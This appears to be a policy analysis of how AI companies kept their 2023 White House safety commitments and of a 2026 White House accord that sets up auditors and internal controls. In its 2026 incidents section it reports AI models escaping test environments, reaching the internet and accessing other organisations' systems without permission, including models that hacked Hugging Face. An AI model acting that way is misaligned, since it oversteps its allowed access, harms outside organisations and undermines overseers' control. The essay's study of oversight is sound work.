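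The rubric explains some of this, since Forum membership earned a company half of the information-sharing points. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute only after her article appeared. But the two assessments are not independent confirmation of each other.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked signatories for written statements on their progress, broken down by commitment if possible. This is a better test of the study's zero scores because the answers arrived within a month of the scoring date.

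Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general statement that didn't follow the numbered commitments. She described testing the company's Nova models across a range of threats, working with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and deception by models, and watermarking the output of Amazon's image and video generators. On security, she mentioned encrypting customers' data and a certification for managing AI risks, but not protecting model weights or detecting insider threats. The study gave Amazon one of three points for weight security, and nothing in the reply would justify a second.

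Google did answer commitment by commitment. On weight security, its reply in the same correspondence cites a general security framework, central security teams and a new industry coalition, but does not mention insider threats. On information sharing, Google lists a contribution to a government programme that widens access to AI research, the safety pledges it made with 15 other developers at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and joint work on guidance and benchmarks. To earn the information-sharing point that Google missed, a company had to give a government unpublished information about a model's risks, and none of these items amounts to that.

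Meta had also counted published material as information sharing. So at least two large companies read this promise more loosely than the scorers did, which probably explains their zeros better than secret cooperation does.

These are still the companies' own accounts. The Brennan Center sent its request to Amazon's press office, which may not know how the company guards its weights or may not be free to explain it. Still, two companies were invited to fill the gaps in their public record on weight security and sharing information with government, and neither did, which makes their zeros on those topics a little more convincing.

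### Weak measures that earn full points

A company can also keep a promise in a way that achieves little. Transformer's 2024 news report *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relies heavily on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

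Bug bounties were his main example. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, while those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone gets a model to help with misuse. Yet OpenAI has both of the study's points for third-party reporting, and Google has one. OpenAI may have widened its scheme between the article and the scoring date, but the study's criteria might not have caught the exclusions anyway, because they cover only whether a company has a bounty and whether it includes AI systems, not which flaws it pays for. The study was therefore too strict in counting the two routes separately, and it also required too little for each.

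Wang and colleagues cite a related argument by Longpre and others (2024) that company policies discourage outsiders from reporting flaws, partly because researchers fear legal action if they probe a system without a promise of protection. A bounty does little to encourage researchers who expect legal action.

The journalism matches the study's scores more closely on red-teaming. Transformer found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, and neither company gets the study's point for covering every risk area. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor to self-replication. That answer would not have earned Meta the point, but it is more informative than a score of zero.

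Transformer also repeated a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed through GPT-4o's internal testing in a week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so they could not have used this report. Their three red-teaming indicators also don't cover how long testers had or whether a bad result could have delayed the launch, and both matter at least as much as whether testing took place.

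(Transformer disclosed that the article's author had a partner working at Google DeepMind. The article criticises Google's bounty along with the others.)

Repeating the same scoring every year would at least show whether companies improve. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the study's method, does this with 100 indicators. Some concern a model's capabilities and risks, as the public reporting commitment does, but others cover subjects such as training data and computing power. A company's total on the index therefore can't be used as its score on the White House promises.

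Regular scoring may also help people outside the companies. Wang and colleagues point to Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored telecoms and technology companies since 2015. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about its 2018 edition and found that it gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Informing campaigners is useful, but it doesn't mean that companies behave better.

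### Incidents in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

All three companies are in the study's top six. This doesn't prove the scores wrong, because they describe documents from 2024 and none of the 30 indicators covers whether a test environment is secure. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to test for dangerous abilities, but the commitments barely addressed the danger of the tests themselves. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would also be unfair. Many of these incidents are known because the companies disclosed them, so the ranking would penalize the openness that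 the study rewards.

OpenAI's record shows that a high disclosure score reveals little about decisions inside a company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had faced much the same complaint about GPT-4o two years earlier.

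But OpenAI also stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No US commitment from 2023 could have compelled it to do that. OpenAI's score of 25 out of 30 would have been very little help in predicting either decision.

### The 2026 accord and the study's recommendations

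Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Precise wording.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
- **A fit with each company's role.** Governments should write commitments for specific companies, or for one layer of the AI supply chain, and make clear which companies belong to it. Asking a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights makes little sense.
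- **Public verification.** Companies should have to show what they did, for example in a report six months after signing.

They thought a separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, already incorporated some of this advice. The accord of 29 September 2026 is a harder test because it covers the most powerful AI models and comes from a different administration.

President Trump signed the 2026 White House accord with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments.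 Microsoft and Amazon, both among the study's top six, did not sign the accord.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the terms. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
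2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The first layer covers the training period and unintended access to other systems, so it addresses the 2026 incidents more directly than the old promises did.

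In other respects the accord is much narrower than the 2023 commitments. Its four layers don't include watermarks, bug bounties, public safety reports or research on societal risks. The 2023 commitments haven't formally lapsed, though. By their own terms they last until regulations cover the same issues, and the accord isn't a regulation. The government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that didn't undo the commitments.

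#### Wording

The accord is more concrete than the 2023 text about structure. A company either has an external auditor or it doesn't.

It is much vaguer about what the structure must achieve. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a company sets a very high threshold for reporting that a model can help with hacking, and its monitoring system applies that threshold perfectly. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works. Without an outside standard for how good the controls must be, a clean audit is weak evidence that the model is safe.

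The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects good results. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions about auditors open.

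Some deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists five in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column below covers whether an outsider could tell if a company had met each one.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company discloses it |
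| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | Only if the company discloses it |

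These dates are a clear improvement on 2023, when the White House set none. But the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that misses this date has not strictly broken its commitment. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* promises "minimum internal standards" but does not define the minimum or specify whether all six companies will share it.

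Companies must hire auditors by a set date but, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since the standards and the first board meeting have the same deadline, a board committee could review compliance before it has an audit, or even before the standards exist.

#### Fit with each company's role

The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and all six signatories develop their own models. The 2023 commitments placed much the same demands on OpenAI as on Palantir, which the study treated as having no model weights to protect.

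The accord still doesn't distinguish between its six signatories. Nvidia mainly makes chips and Google works at several levels of the supply chain, yet both have the same four duties as Anthropic. The terms that webindia123 quotes also don't set a threshold for a frontier model, so a company could argue, as it could in 2023, that a particular release falls outside the promise. Nor does the accord cover companies that haven't signed, such as Amazon, which seems an obvious candidate because it tests its own models for weapons risks.

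#### Verification

External auditors could overcome the secrecy that limited the study. They could inspect a company's protections for model weights, or its insider threat programme, and publish a conclusion without revealing anything that would help a thief.

That only works if the conclusion is public. Under the accord's reported terms, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. According to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but neither group is guaranteed a report to base that confidence on. If researchers scored the accord in 2027 by the study's method, they could easily end up with another table of zeros that mean "no public evidence".

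The task force is a partial substitute. The 2023 commitments had no body to monitor them, but the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has already met the companies and obtained dates. Officials who keep asking questions may get answers that outsiders can't. However, the pledges remain voluntary, and neither the accord nor the December announcement sets a penalty for missing a deadline.

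Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Kelley Drye's argument that the FTC could enforce the 2023 commitments should also apply to the accord, since the companies' leaders signed it. But broken promises would still be hard to detect.

### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of voluntary commitments usually argue first that companies can agree to them faster than legislators can pass laws. Six companies agreed to the accord while Congress was at an impasse over AI law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House task force report obsolete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before a government fixes one in law, and pursue goals other than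 limiting their legal risk.

The administration prefers this approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The approach also has support outside government. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

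Trump argued that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to examine them. That is a reason to use expert auditors, as the accord already does, but not to make the audits voluntary. Banks and drug companies are also complicated, and they still have to submit to outside inspections.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start, and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This is less reassuring because the Biden administration also presented its commitments as a first step, and three years later the next step is another voluntary agreement, from a president who opposes federal AI legislation. NPR reports that the companies were already doing some of what the accord asks, or had promised it before.

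The main objection is that companies face strong pressure to release models quickly, and will abandon promises that carry no penalty when keeping them becomes expensive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had made a milder version of this point in 2024, telling Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that external assessments would eventually need "teeth".

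The evidence from the 2023 commitments supports the critics on one point in particular: companies did more of what was cheap or good for business, such as describing what their models can do, than of what might embarrass them, such as publishing the results of adversarial tests. An external audit could also embarrass a company. It is most valuable when it finds a serious problem just before a launch, which is also when the company has the most reason to dispute the finding or narrow the audit's scope. Under the accord, the company's own board settles that dispute.

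This doesn't show that binding rules would work better. Wang and colleagues note that both kinds of AI policy are so recent that there is little evidence on how they compare, and a badly written law could produce its own paperwork and loopholes. But even such a law would give someone outside the company the power to demand the audit.

Courts may provide some of that pressure before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, in which the plaintiffs argue that the autonomy of its models is no defence. Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply.
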